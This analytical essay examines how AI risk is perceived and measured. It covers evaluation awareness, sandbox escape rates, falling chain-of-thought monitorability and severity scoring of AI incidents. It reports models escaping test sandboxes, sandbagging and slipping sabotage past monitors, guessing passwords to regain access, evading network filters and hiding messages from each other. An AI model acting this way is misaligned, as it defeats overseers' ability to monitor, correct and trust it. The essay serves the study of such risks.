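An engineer who became less worried because of the middle column could name a finding unrelated to tone as her reason. The right-hand column is a reason for caution. It measures evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise when someone is testing it. Researchers read the model's internal activity and counted the transcripts in which this recognition shaped a substantive choice. Awareness can also rise quickly during training. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that it rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental OpenAI training run.

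To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose a model never leaves the sandbox when it suspects a test. If Mythos 5.1 suspected a test in 35% of scenarios, it left the sandbox in 21 / 0.65, or about 32%, of the rest. If Mythos 5.2 suspected one in 43%, it left in 3.1 / 0.57, or about 5.4%, of the rest, which is still a large improvement. But the awareness figures come from a different set of tests, and a weakened sandbox may be easier to recognise as a test. If Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in 95% of the sandbox scenarios, it left in 62% of the others, and most of the apparent improvement could be due to the model suspecting tests more often.

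The timing makes that less likely. Between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, the escape rate fell by more than five sixths while measured awareness rose by only one point. Unless awareness rose much more in the sandbox than elsewhere, Anthropic probably did make its models better at staying inside.

cheema complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about how awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. That is a fair complaint, because a model might recognise every test and still behave the same way outside them. Anthropic could run the same scenarios with more and fewer clues that they are tests, and publish both escape rates. The company has taken some steps to make its tests realistic. For Opus 5, it used real sandboxes and its own code, and it thought awareness was unlikely to have significantly undermined its conclusions. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August lists the possibility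 that awareness is more common than the company believes as one of its limitations.

### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they act. A monitor, usually another AI model, can read these steps and catch a plan to deceive someone before the first model carries it out. Monitorability is how well a monitor can do this.

Monitorability fell with GPT-6 Astra, even as many measures of its behaviour improved. OpenAI found that Astra could control its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to write anything incriminating in it. When researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI calling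 the drop in monitorability a "substantial decrease".

A cleaner chain of thought is therefore ambiguous in much the same way as a polite conversation. For a monitor that relies on it:

number of flags = number of bad actions × share that the monitor detects

Flags may fall by half because the model misbehaves half as often, or because the monitor detects half as large a share of its misbehavior. Suppose Sol took 100 bad actions and its monitor flagged 80 of them. Astra would get 40 flags if it took 50 bad actions and its monitor also detected 80%, or if it took 100 and its monitor detected only 40%. Tests that record what a model does to files and accounts help separate these cases, and OpenAI reported improvements on such tests too.

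Most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, and the company saw no sign that Astra hid messages inside innocent-looking text. These tests don't show that a model hides its reasoning when nobody asks it to. But because it can do so on request, a clean chain of thought should reassure people less than it used to.

Some experts worried more about the precedent OpenAI was setting with Astra. The model uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same parts of a model repeatedly and so can do more of their work without producing text. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts feared that OpenAI's choice would normalise the technique until other companies built models whose reasoning nobody could read. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry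 standard for monitorability. Without one, companies could come to accept slightly less readable reasoning with each new model, as NASA came to accept damaged seals.

### Why Anthropic's risk rating went up

Anthropic's rating of alignment risk, the risk of serious harm from a model acting against its developers' intentions, has risen while its models' measured behaviour has mostly improved. This began with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Overview*, a guide to that model's system card, describes it as both the company's best-aligned model and the one with the greatest alignment risk. The model's rate of destructive actions was 0.8%, compared with 25% two generations earlier.

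In July, Anthropic rated the risk for Opus 5 as "very low", but higher than for models before Mythos Preview. Opus 5 had the company's best scores so far on its automated behavioural audit of thousands of simulated situations, but in rare cases during internal use, it tried to get around restrictions to finish a task. An early version that had been logged out of a service tried to get back in by guessing common passwords.

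On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the rating to "low rather than very low". The company said it had become less certain after recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. Three weeks later, it kept the rating at "low" for Opus 5.5, although Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reported that the model did better than every earlier one on the behavioural audit. So Opus 5.5 didn't cause the change, and the higher rating isn't evidence that it behaves worse than Opus 5.

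A more capable model can pose more risk even if it misbehaves less often, because each lapse could do more damage. A company can also discover that its tests missed something, as Anthropic said it had in September. Anyone who had relied on Anthropic's earlier reassurance should then have become somewhat more worried, however pleasant the models were to use.

These ratings are imprecise because Anthropic attaches no probability to "low" or "very low", so the change could represent a small increase in risk or a tenfold one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the risk is still low, but says that the company gathers a lot of data and then goes by "vibes". Anthropic also has a commercial interest in low ratings, which makes its decision to raise a rating more believable.

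### An experiment that would separate tone from danger

Comparing 2023 with 2026 can't show whether people respond to tone or to danger, because both changed. Sydney was rude and weak, while the newest models are polite and powerful. An experiment could test the two missing combinations, a polite weak system and a rude powerful one.

Researchers would write four descriptions of an AI system. In two of them, it can only write text. In the other two, it can find unknown security flaws and take over a company's network without help. Within each pair, one system insults users and declares its love for them, and the other is courteous. Each participant would read only one description, chosen at random, because people who saw a rude and a polite version side by side could guess the purpose and correct for it. They would then rate their concern about catastrophe from systems of this kind on a 100-point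 scale. The average ratings might follow one of these patterns:

| What concern responds to | Rude, weak | Polite, weak | Rude, powerful | Polite, powerful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 30 | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| Tone | 65 | 35 | 65 | 35 |
| Capability, unless polish hides it | 30 | 30 | 70 | 35 |

The first pattern would support the view that people's judgement is calibrated, and would be evidence against polish as an explanation for falling concern. The second would show that polish can lower concern by itself. It is the only pattern in which people worry less about a polite, powerful system than about a rude, weak one. In the third, people notice danger only when the system also sounds dangerous. That would be the most worrying result, because the systems that most need attention would get little of it.

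Participants could reasonably treat rudeness as a sign that the developer has poor control of the system. To allow for this, the researchers could tell half of each group that an operator chose the system's tone with a setting that has no effect on its actions. If the effect of tone disappears in that half, people had been using tone as evidence, and if it persists, tone is affecting them directly.

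To also test habituation, researchers would tell all participants that twenty incidents with unrelated AI systems had ended harmlessly, but have only half read about them one by one. If that half were less concerned than the other under all four descriptions, repetition would be the likely cause, since both had the same essential facts. If reading the reports made no difference but politeness did, polish would be the better explanation.

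If ratings typically vary by 25 points between people, the experiment would need about 780 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect of tone. Telling the second pattern from the third when the effects are small would take about four times as many, because it requires detecting a five-point difference between tone's effect on ratings of weak systems and its effect on ratings of powerful ones.

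Researchers should also ask participants to estimate the probability of catastrophe and say what share of a fixed budget they would spend on prevention, because tone might change how people feel without changing what they believe or do. Asking how useful the system seems would help researchers tell whether polish affects concern through familiarity or liking.

AI company staff and safety campaigners should take part as well as the public. If the staff's ratings fell by 30 points when a powerful system was polite, their calm about the models they work with would deserve less weight. The campaigners' alarm at the next disturbing transcript would also deserve less weight if their ratings rose by 30 points when a weak system was rude.

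## Is anyone tracking how severe incidents are, or only how many there are?

By the end of her year, the engineer was adding a line to a spreadsheet for each new incident. A faked log file and a break-in at a hospital each counted as one line. If she grows calmer or more alarmed because the number of lines changed this year, she is relying on a count that can fall even when the danger is rising.

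A few organisations do score severity, including METR and a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). But none of the public records is yet good enough to show whether AI incidents are getting worse.

### Fewer incidents, more harm

Here are two invented years of incidents:

| | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 90 | 9 | 1 | 100 |
| Year two | 40 | 14 | 6 | 60 |

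The count falls by 40%, while severe incidents rise sixfold. To combine the two, an observer has to decide how much worse a severe incident is than a minor one. With weights of 1, 10 and 100:

severity in year one = 90 × 1 + 9 × 10 + 1 × 100 = 280

severity in year two = 40 × 1 + 14 × 10 + 6 × 100 = 780

The total nearly triples. Other weights give very different results:

| Each level is worse than the one below by a factor of | Year one | Year two | Change |
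|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a plain count) | 100 | 60 | −40% |
| 2 | 112 | 92 | −18% |
| 3 | 126 | 136 | +8% |
| 10 | 280 | 780 | +179% |
| 100 | 10,990 | 61,440 | +459% |

The total rises whenever the factor is above about 2.7. Harms from accidents usually range over several orders of magnitude, so a factor of ten seems more realistic than two, and year two was probably worse. How much worse depends mostly on the weights chosen, so whoever publishes such a total should choose them before seeing the incidents and also show the total under other weights.

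Large weights also make the total depend on very few cases. If the scorers had called two of the six severe incidents moderate, the total for year two would be 600 instead of 780. Even if severe incidents were equally likely in both years, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that at least six of the seven fell in year two. So the rise is fairly good evidence of a change, but not proof.

### What else changes a count

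The number of incidents on record depends on four things:

recorded incidents = tasks × incidents per task × share that people notice × share that they report

The number of reported incidents depends on how hard companies look for them as well as on how their systems behave. OpenAI announced on 16 September 2026 that it would now investigate and report misalignment, according to Mother Jones' *AI companies say they're investigating tens of thousands of rogue bot incidents* (2026). Its count would rise after that date even if its models behaved as before. If another company cut its monitoring staff, its count would fall, which might reassure people even though they had more reason to worry.

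Growth in use also matters. If severe incidents rose from one to six in a year while the number of tasks done by AI agents rose from 10 million to 100 million, the rate of severe incidents fell from 0.1 to 0.06 per million tasks. People can easily quote only the count or only the rate, depending on how worried they already are.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* is one of the few studies that report a rate. It measures how often, per session, a coding agent gives a false impression of success after a mistake its user would want to know about. Such cases are rare, but coding agents now write so much software that even a low rate produces many of them. According to the paper, its rates shouldn't be used to compare models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

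### The injury rate at BP

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP then set up an independent panel, led by former US Secretary of State James Baker, to review safety at its five American refineries. *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007) distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which mostly hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, corrosion, excessive pressure and similar conditions that can lead to an explosion.

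BP had worked hard on personal safety, and its injury rates had improved significantly. The panel found that the company "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign that its process safety was also acceptable, and that this created false confidence. Falls are far more common than explosions, so an injury rate mostly measures falls, and better handrails will lower it without reducing the danger from a corroded pipe.

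The panel didn't investigate what caused the explosion, and its report doesn't show that a better statistic would have prevented it. But the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which did investigate the cause, also called on BP to improve its incident reporting and use new safety indicators. Two other fatal incidents at Texas City in 2004 were more direct warnings than the injury rate.

An AI company could make BP's mistake by counting every complaint about its products in one total. Most complaints will be about wrong answers, rude replies and refusals of harmless requests. If the company fixes many of those problems, the total will fall, even if its agents are breaking out of test environments more often. Wrong answers and escapes may have quite different causes, so a fall in one is weak evidence about the other. An observer concerned about catastrophe needs to track separately the kinds of incident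 that could lead to one.

### How nuclear regulators grade events that hurt nobody

The nuclear industry has had a severity scale since 1990, when experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale. IAEA's *INES* (2009), the scale's manual, describes seven levels, each meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Chernobyl is rated Level 7, Three Mile Island Level 5, and an event in which radiation kills one person Level 4.

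Most of the events that the scale covers are failures of equipment or procedure that harm nobody, so rating them by harm alone would put nearly all of them at Level 0. Raters therefore also consider how bad an accident could have been if every safety provision had failed, and how many provisions were left. A harmless event can reach Level 3, but only if the worst case was an accident at Level 5 or above. Raters can add a level to the basic rating for factors such as a poor safety culture or a single cause that disabled several safeguards. An event's final rating is the highest it gets on any of the criteria.

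Raters judge large accidents by how much radioactive material escaped rather than by the dose people received. A quick evacuation can keep doses small even after a terrible accident, so a rating based on doses would make that accident look minor.

An AI incident on 20 September 2026 shows how this might carry over. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* describes an OpenAI research model that got around network filters during training and contacted an outside chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic "kill switch" then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before engineers stopped it by hand.

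This incident scores close to zero on its outcome but looks worse on its barriers, because the filters and the automatic stop both failed. The monitoring and the manual stop worked, though slowly. The rater would still have to judge what the model could have done in two and a half hours, which is harder than making the same judgement about a reactor, because engineers know how much radioactive material a reactor contains.

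An AI version of the nuclear scale would share its limits. The scale's manual warns against using it to compare the safety of facilities, organisations or countries, because they report minor events differently and serious events are too few for meaningful statistics. Comparisons over time would have the same two problems. The scale also excludes malicious acts, so an AI version would need its own rules for misuse.

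### What the AI records contain

The AI Incident Database indexes harms and near harms from news articles and other reports, and its numbering had reached 1697 by September 2026. Its front page lists incidents without a severity score. A count gives the same weight to a recent entry about an AI note-taker that added a false claim about drug use to an Australian patient's medical record as to another about a man who reportedly used ChatGPT to plan a knife attack that seriously injured three five-year-olds in Zürich.

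An incident's entry date also depends on when the editors get to it. That September, they added the arrest of a Kansas police lieutenant who had used a licence-plate reader to track his estranged wife. A local station had covered the story in October 2022, so a count by entry date would place it almost four years too late.

MIT's AI Incident Tracker adds the missing severity scores by having a language model read the database's reports and rate each incident's severity for ten types of harm. *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a pilot study in which two expert reviewers independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Several language models matched the reviewers' eventual consensus at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other, but the reviewers' low agreement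 made that an easy standard to meet.

Language models can also keep their ratings within a narrow range, which would make a rise in severe incidents hard to see. MIT plans to reclassify the whole database with a newer model and better instructions. This should make scores for old and new incidents comparable within the new edition, but not with scores from the previous one. Reclassifying won't correct for changes in which incidents journalists cover.

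The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, also runs an incident monitor, which draws on news coverage and so has the same weakness. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event that has led to harm, and an AI hazard as one that could plausibly lead to harm. This distinction keeps near misses in the record but doesn't show how bad a hazard could have been.

METR's record is the most relevant to catastrophe, because it covers only cases in which an AI agent deliberately acted against its users' intentions. METR collected them for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases:

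| Where METR found them | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Its own tests of the companies' models | 18 |
| Anthropic's published system cards | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared them anonymously | 2 |

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) scores each incident for overreach, which is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and for deceptiveness, which is the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal what it had done. Each score has four tiers, based on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. As in the nuclear approach, a harmless incident can still get a high score. Claude Opus 4.7 then places each incident within its tier. Seven of the incidents come from that model's system card, so it would be sensible to have people or another company's model check the scores, although there is no sign that it was lenient.

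The total of 44 incidents means very little. The 18 from METR's tests are the ones its staff found most interesting among more than 100 cheating solutions. Nearly half of the list comes from Anthropic's system cards, perhaps only because Anthropic publishes more detail than its competitors. METR also adds incidents as it finds them, so a longer list next year wouldn't show that agents had become worse.

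The scores are more informative. In 25 incidents, the agent both overreached and deceived people, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely. The agent never effectively disabled monitors or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents. But incidents that an agent hid well are less likely to be on the list, and METR says it can't rule out much more severe ones that companies didn't catch or report.

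These scores cover only one round of assessment, so they don't yet show a trend. In *Landmark new METR report*, Wiblin (May 2026) said that a second round would begin in a few months. If METR uses the same tiers and searches equally hard in each round, an observer could compare the proportion of incidents in the top tiers.

### "Tens of thousands" of incidents

*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article published on 26 September 2026, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. In each, a model had done something that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as leaving a test environment or trying to bypass a monitor. The figure came from unnamed sources, who expected it to grow.

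The total combines incidents from internal tests with incidents in the real world. Some of the tests were attempts to make the models misbehave. The total also includes both failed and successful attempts to get around safeguards, and most of the incidents aren't known to have caused any harm outside the companies.

Other outlets soon repeated the figure, sometimes with changes. Mother Jones described the incidents as behaviour that the companies facilitate for safety testing, which leaves out real-world incidents. Parekh (2026) wrote in the newsletter *AI* that a trickle of incidents had become a flood. These accounts all rely on the Axios report for the figure, so a reader who sees it in four places still has only one piece of evidence.

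There is no earlier figure to compare it with. If the companies had searched their 2025 records as thoroughly, they might have found only a few hundred incidents, or just as many as they found this time, in the tens of thousands. The high count could reflect more misbehaviour, more investigation, or both.

The number of test runs is just as vague. Mills was told that AI companies do hundreds of thousands of them or more. If 30,000 incidents came from 300,000 runs, models misbehaved in at most 10% of runs, but if they came from 3 million, the share was at most 1%.

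It isn't clear what counts as one incident. Parekh cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's agents hit a United Nations data site more than 16,000 times between April and June. An investigator could record that as one incident or as more than 16,000.

The report shows that companies find a lot of this behaviour once they look for it, so anyone who thought such incidents were rare has good reason to change their mind. But it doesn't justify much more alarm than that unless somebody publishes how severe the incidents were. The remark that most caused no known harm isn't very reassuring, since most of the events that nuclear regulators grade also cause no harm.

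### Do incidents shrink on inspection?

Some people conclude from the events of 2026 that AI incidents look frightening in headlines but turn out to be minor. AI Central, a newsletter, writes that "each incident deflated" when examined individually. In one of its examples, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia's police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder during a test in July, and the tip ended up in a spam filter. In another, the Wikimedia Foundation disclosed that OpenAI's agents had made unauthorised edits on its sites. The foundation confirmed that the agents hadn't altered any public-facing content or compromised any systems. The newsletter compares coverage of these incidents to coverage of plane crashes, since safe operation isn't news in either case.

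The argument is right that denominators matter and that first reports are often wrong. But not all of its own examples turn out to be trivial. Wikimedia also believed that the agents' millions of automated requests may have contributed to a partial outage of Wikidata, its public database, and that would be actual harm. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic didn't discover the false tip until late September. For about two months, only the spam filter and the police's own procedures could prevent the tip from leading to an investigation.

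Someone who expects the typical incident to turn out half as bad as its headline suggests should halve their estimate of its severity on first reading, by conservation of expected evidence. After that, some incidents should turn out worse than expected and others better. The Hugging Face break-in looked worse after OpenAI's technical report, which found that the models responsible had been leaving each other messages since May, according to Tom's Hardware. Someone who remembers only the incidents that turned out less serious than they first seemed will become less concerned than the full record justifies.

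The main reply to the argument is that a harmless outcome shouldn't get a score of zero if it was harmless by luck. Imagine that an agent steals a password for a payment system, tries to use it and finds that it has expired. The actual harm is zero. But suppose one in five such passwords would have worked, and a working one would have led to severe harm half the time. With a weight of 100 for severe harm:

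expected severity = 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10

So the incident should count as much as one moderate incident. Suppose instead that the password had worked, but a second person had to approve every payment and would stop 99% of harmful ones. If any payment that got through would do severe harm, the expected severity is 0.01 × 100 = 1. Nobody loses money in either case, but the first incident is ten times as serious because the company can't count on the next password having expired.

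By this standard, the false murder tip deserves a fairly low score because Philadelphia's police have a person review every tip before it reaches an investigator. A spam filter happened to catch the tip first, but that isn't why the score is low. The tip would deserve a higher score if it had gone straight to a detective's phone.

When raters score potential harm, a worried person can imagine a catastrophe at the end of any incident. The nuclear scale limits this by capping harmless events at Level 3, and an AI scale could have a similar cap. Raters also need facts about how far the agent would have gone, so that they rely less on guesswork. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports METR's proposal that companies log incidents systematically and that independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The researchers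 would try to establish whether the agent would have done something more severe under different circumstances, partly by running the same models in similar situations.

An incident log should record actual and potential harm in separate columns, because they can move in opposite directions. If actual harm stays low while potential harm rises, people may be relying more on luck or on their last safeguard. Someone who sees only the figures for actual harm would think nothing had changed.

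### What a usable record would need

The severity scale has to stay fixed, with written examples for each level, so that "severe" means the same thing in 2026 and 2028. If the scorers find that the scale is wrong, they can change it, but then they have to rescore every incident since the start. The record also needs a denominator that reflects how often the harm could have occurred. For agents that might steal money or break into networks, the number of tasks done with access to payments or outside systems would be much better than the number of users. The record should also state how hard people searched for incidents each year, or reviewers should check everything in a random sample of agents' work, which removes most of the effect of reporting.

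Scorers shouldn't know which company or year an incident comes from. An employee might underrate the severity of incidents involving her own company's model, and a campaigner might overrate it. When scorers judge potential harm, they also shouldn't know how the incident ended, since people tend to rate a near miss much like a success. Hiding these details won't work for famous incidents, which any scorer will recognise, so the record should include results with and without them.

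Each incident also needs several scorers. If agreement between two people is as low as the 0.31 in MIT's pilot, a single score is mostly noise. Averaging helps as long as the scorers' errors are independent:

reliability of the average of k scorers = 0.31k / (1 + 0.31 × (k − 1))

Five scorers would bring the reliability to about 0.69, and ten to about 0.82.

Finally, the scorers should rate some old incidents again each year, mixed in with the new ones and with the dates hidden, to check whether their standard has changed. Suppose the 2025 incidents averaged 6 out of 10 when first scored, and the 2026 incidents average 5. If the same people now give the 2025 incidents an average of 4, they are scoring the same incidents two points lower than they did a year ago. By their current standard, the 2026 incidents are a point more severe than those of 2025.

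Habituation would produce a drop like that, and a plain count of incidents wouldn't show it. But the scores may also have dropped because the scorers learned something. If they can explain that the stolen passwords in several of the 2025 incidents turned out to be useless, the original 6 was too high and the lower scores correct it. Habituation is more likely if the facts on file haven't changed in a year and nobody has learned anything new about the barriers.

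## Did the forecasts behind the lower concern hold up?

Rescoring old incidents shows whether people now judge them differently, but lower concern about AI also depends on what people expect to happen. Suppose the engineer lowered her estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from 20% to 8% in early 2025 for two reasons. She expected models to stay poor at hacking for several years, and she expected her company's monitors to catch nearly every agent that went beyond its task. By late 2026, an observer can check how both forecasts have turned out.

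If the engineer had learned something true about these systems, most of the forecasts that made her calmer should have come true. Someone who has just got used to bad news may have no forecasts, because habituation doesn't require any. A failed forecast is especially informative when the person who made it stays just as calm. If models became good at hacking within a year, contrary to the engineer's forecast, and she is still at 8%, she either has a new reason for her calm or never depended on the old one.

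### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose an engineer gives an 80% chance that a rival's next model will escape from a test environment, and it does. She also gives a 30% chance that her own company's model will escape, and it doesn't. The squared differences are 0.04 and 0.09, so her Brier score is 0.065.

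Brier score = ((0.8 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)²) / 2 = (0.04 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.065

A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. (Lewis's scores of 0.180 and 0.196, mentioned earlier, also count the squared gap for the event not happening, which doubles every figure.) If the engineer believes p but says q, her expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

This is lowest when q equals p, so she can't expect to improve her score by stating a calmer number than she believes.

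A forecaster's accuracy depends on both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. For example, three people might forecast 100 possible AI incidents, of which 20 happen. The 100 include 20 that involve agents with access to outside systems, and 16 of those happen, compared with 4 of the other 80.

| | Forecast for the 20 cases with outside access | Forecast for the other 80 | Brier score |
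|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 20% | 20% | 0.160 |
| Ben | 80% | 5% | 0.070 |
| Carla | 50% | 40% | 0.186 |

Ann is perfectly calibrated, because 20% of the events she gave a 20% chance happened, but she couldn't tell which ones would. Ben is calibrated and can also tell the two groups apart. Carla sorts the cases as well as Ben does, but her probabilities are so far off that she scores worse than Ann.

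Someone who has stopped paying attention to incidents might, like Ann, give every hazard the same low probability, and their calibration could look fine for years. So an observer should also check whether someone who has grown calmer can still say which systems are likely to cause trouble.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the largest test of forecasts about human extinction, ran from June to October 2022. It asked experts and superforecasters about AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats, and included dozens of shorter-run questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Participants could earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds.

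The experts weren't a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement has long treated AI as a possible cause of extinction. People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and disease, so some of the disagreement may come from how people judge danger in general.

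By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the average probability that each group had given to four results in AI:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition maths problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
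| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If we treat these as yes-or-no forecasts, the superforecasters' Brier score is about 0.82 and the experts' about 0.58, both far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time. These scores somewhat exaggerate the failure, because one surprise, the rapid improvement of large language models, probably explains all four results. But the superforecasters, who were less concerned, were clearly more wrong about AI progress than the experts. A superforecaster who wasn't worried in 2022 because they expected AI to improve slowly no longer has that reason.

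The two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50.

Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about improbable events that didn't happen. So anyone can build a respectable record by predicting that nothing unusual will happen, which is what a thoroughly habituated person would predict. Before crediting a calm forecast, an observer should check that it beat the no-change rule on questions where something did change.

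The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The tournament's organisers had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run estimates to trust, but the results don't show that better forecasters were either more or less worried.

This doesn't prove that forecasting skill is irrelevant to predicting extinction. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, so there was little difference in skill to compare with their extinction forecasts. The people most and least worried about AI had also largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators, so we can learn little from those outcomes about which group is right about extinction.

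### What the expert panel expected

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public, called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In late 2025, it asked what score the best AI system would get on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

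The problems change every quarter, and a later set may be harder. A reader of the Institute's report pointed out that this set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while the experts' 14% corresponds to about two. The reader added that four earlier models had each solved one problem, three different problems in all, so GPT-5.2 was a smaller improvement than the scores suggest. With so few problems, a system that scores 33% could have a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 60%. The forecast for 2026 was still too low, because it was for the best score, and 33% has already been recorded.

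A calibrated forecaster's median should be too low about half the time, so one low forecast doesn't show bias. But most of the misses have been underestimates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by Steinhardt between 2021 and 2023 in which AI experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. In spring 2026, when AI could complete 1.5-hour software tasks with 80% reliability, the panel forecast what length it would reach by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

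People on the panel did respond to the year's evidence. In the same survey, 264 experts and superforecasters estimated how much AI would affect society by 2040, nine months after first answering the question. On a ten-level scale where electricity is at level 8, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' larger shift makes sense if they had underestimated AI more, though the panel and the tournament didn't necessarily include the same people. A large effect could also be a good one, and about 70% of superforecasters expected AI's overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive.

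### The worried forecasters' record

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI automates programming and then becomes superintelligent within 2027. It includes many testable predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that progress on its quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the pace it had predicted, while most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule.

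At 65% of the predicted pace, a development forecast to take 21 months would take about 32. The scenario's takeoff, the period when AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence, would then begin in late 2027 instead of early 2027 and finish in mid-2029. The forecasters also expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, so their adjusted estimate for takeoff was mid-2028 to mid-2030.

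The 65% figure combines very different results. The forecasters predicted a score of 85% on the programming test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%, barely above the starting point of 72%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The figure also depends on how the forecasters averaged the results. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so they averaged by category. It is reassuring that they chose the method with the lower result, because they were grading their own predictions.

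Someone who believed the scenario's dates in 2025 could therefore point to a specific reason for being less worried about 2027. A calibrated decline in concern should rest on a reason like this, but the decline should be limited, because slower progress reduces the chance of catastrophe by a given date much more than it reduces the chance of one eventually. The AI Futures Project moved its own expected dates later during 2025, then slightly earlier again in a later update (2026).

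Other forecasters made the same mix of errors. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, reviewed its author's predictions for 2025, which were somewhat too high for benchmark scores and much too low for revenue. Epoch AI, a research group, found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to make more aggressive benchmark forecasts. Some individual predictions were much too bold. *2025 in AI predictions* lists one from Aidan McLau, who gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, but none did. People who expect rapid progress aren't necessarily worried about AI risk, so not all of these errors count against the worried side.

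Critics sometimes describe that record as far worse. The cognitive scientist Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, approvingly quotes Casey Mock's judgement that worried forecasters' predictions have been wrong "nearly without exception". The graded predictions in *AI 2027* don't fit that description. Mock is more convincing when he argues that these forecasters treat politics as too stable and predictable, since a scenario can get the technology roughly right and still be wrong about what governments do with it.

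### Kapoor and Narayanan grade their own view

In September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed how well their view of AI as a normal technology had held up. They are a useful test because their calm had rested on stated reasons. The evidence supports some of their verdicts better than others:

| Claim | Their verdict | How well their evidence supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The important risks arise when people deploy AI | They paid too little attention to development and testing | Very well |
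| Companies will take basic precautions | Too confident | Very well |
| Capabilities won't improve quickly in areas such as hacking | They underestimated the speed | Partly |
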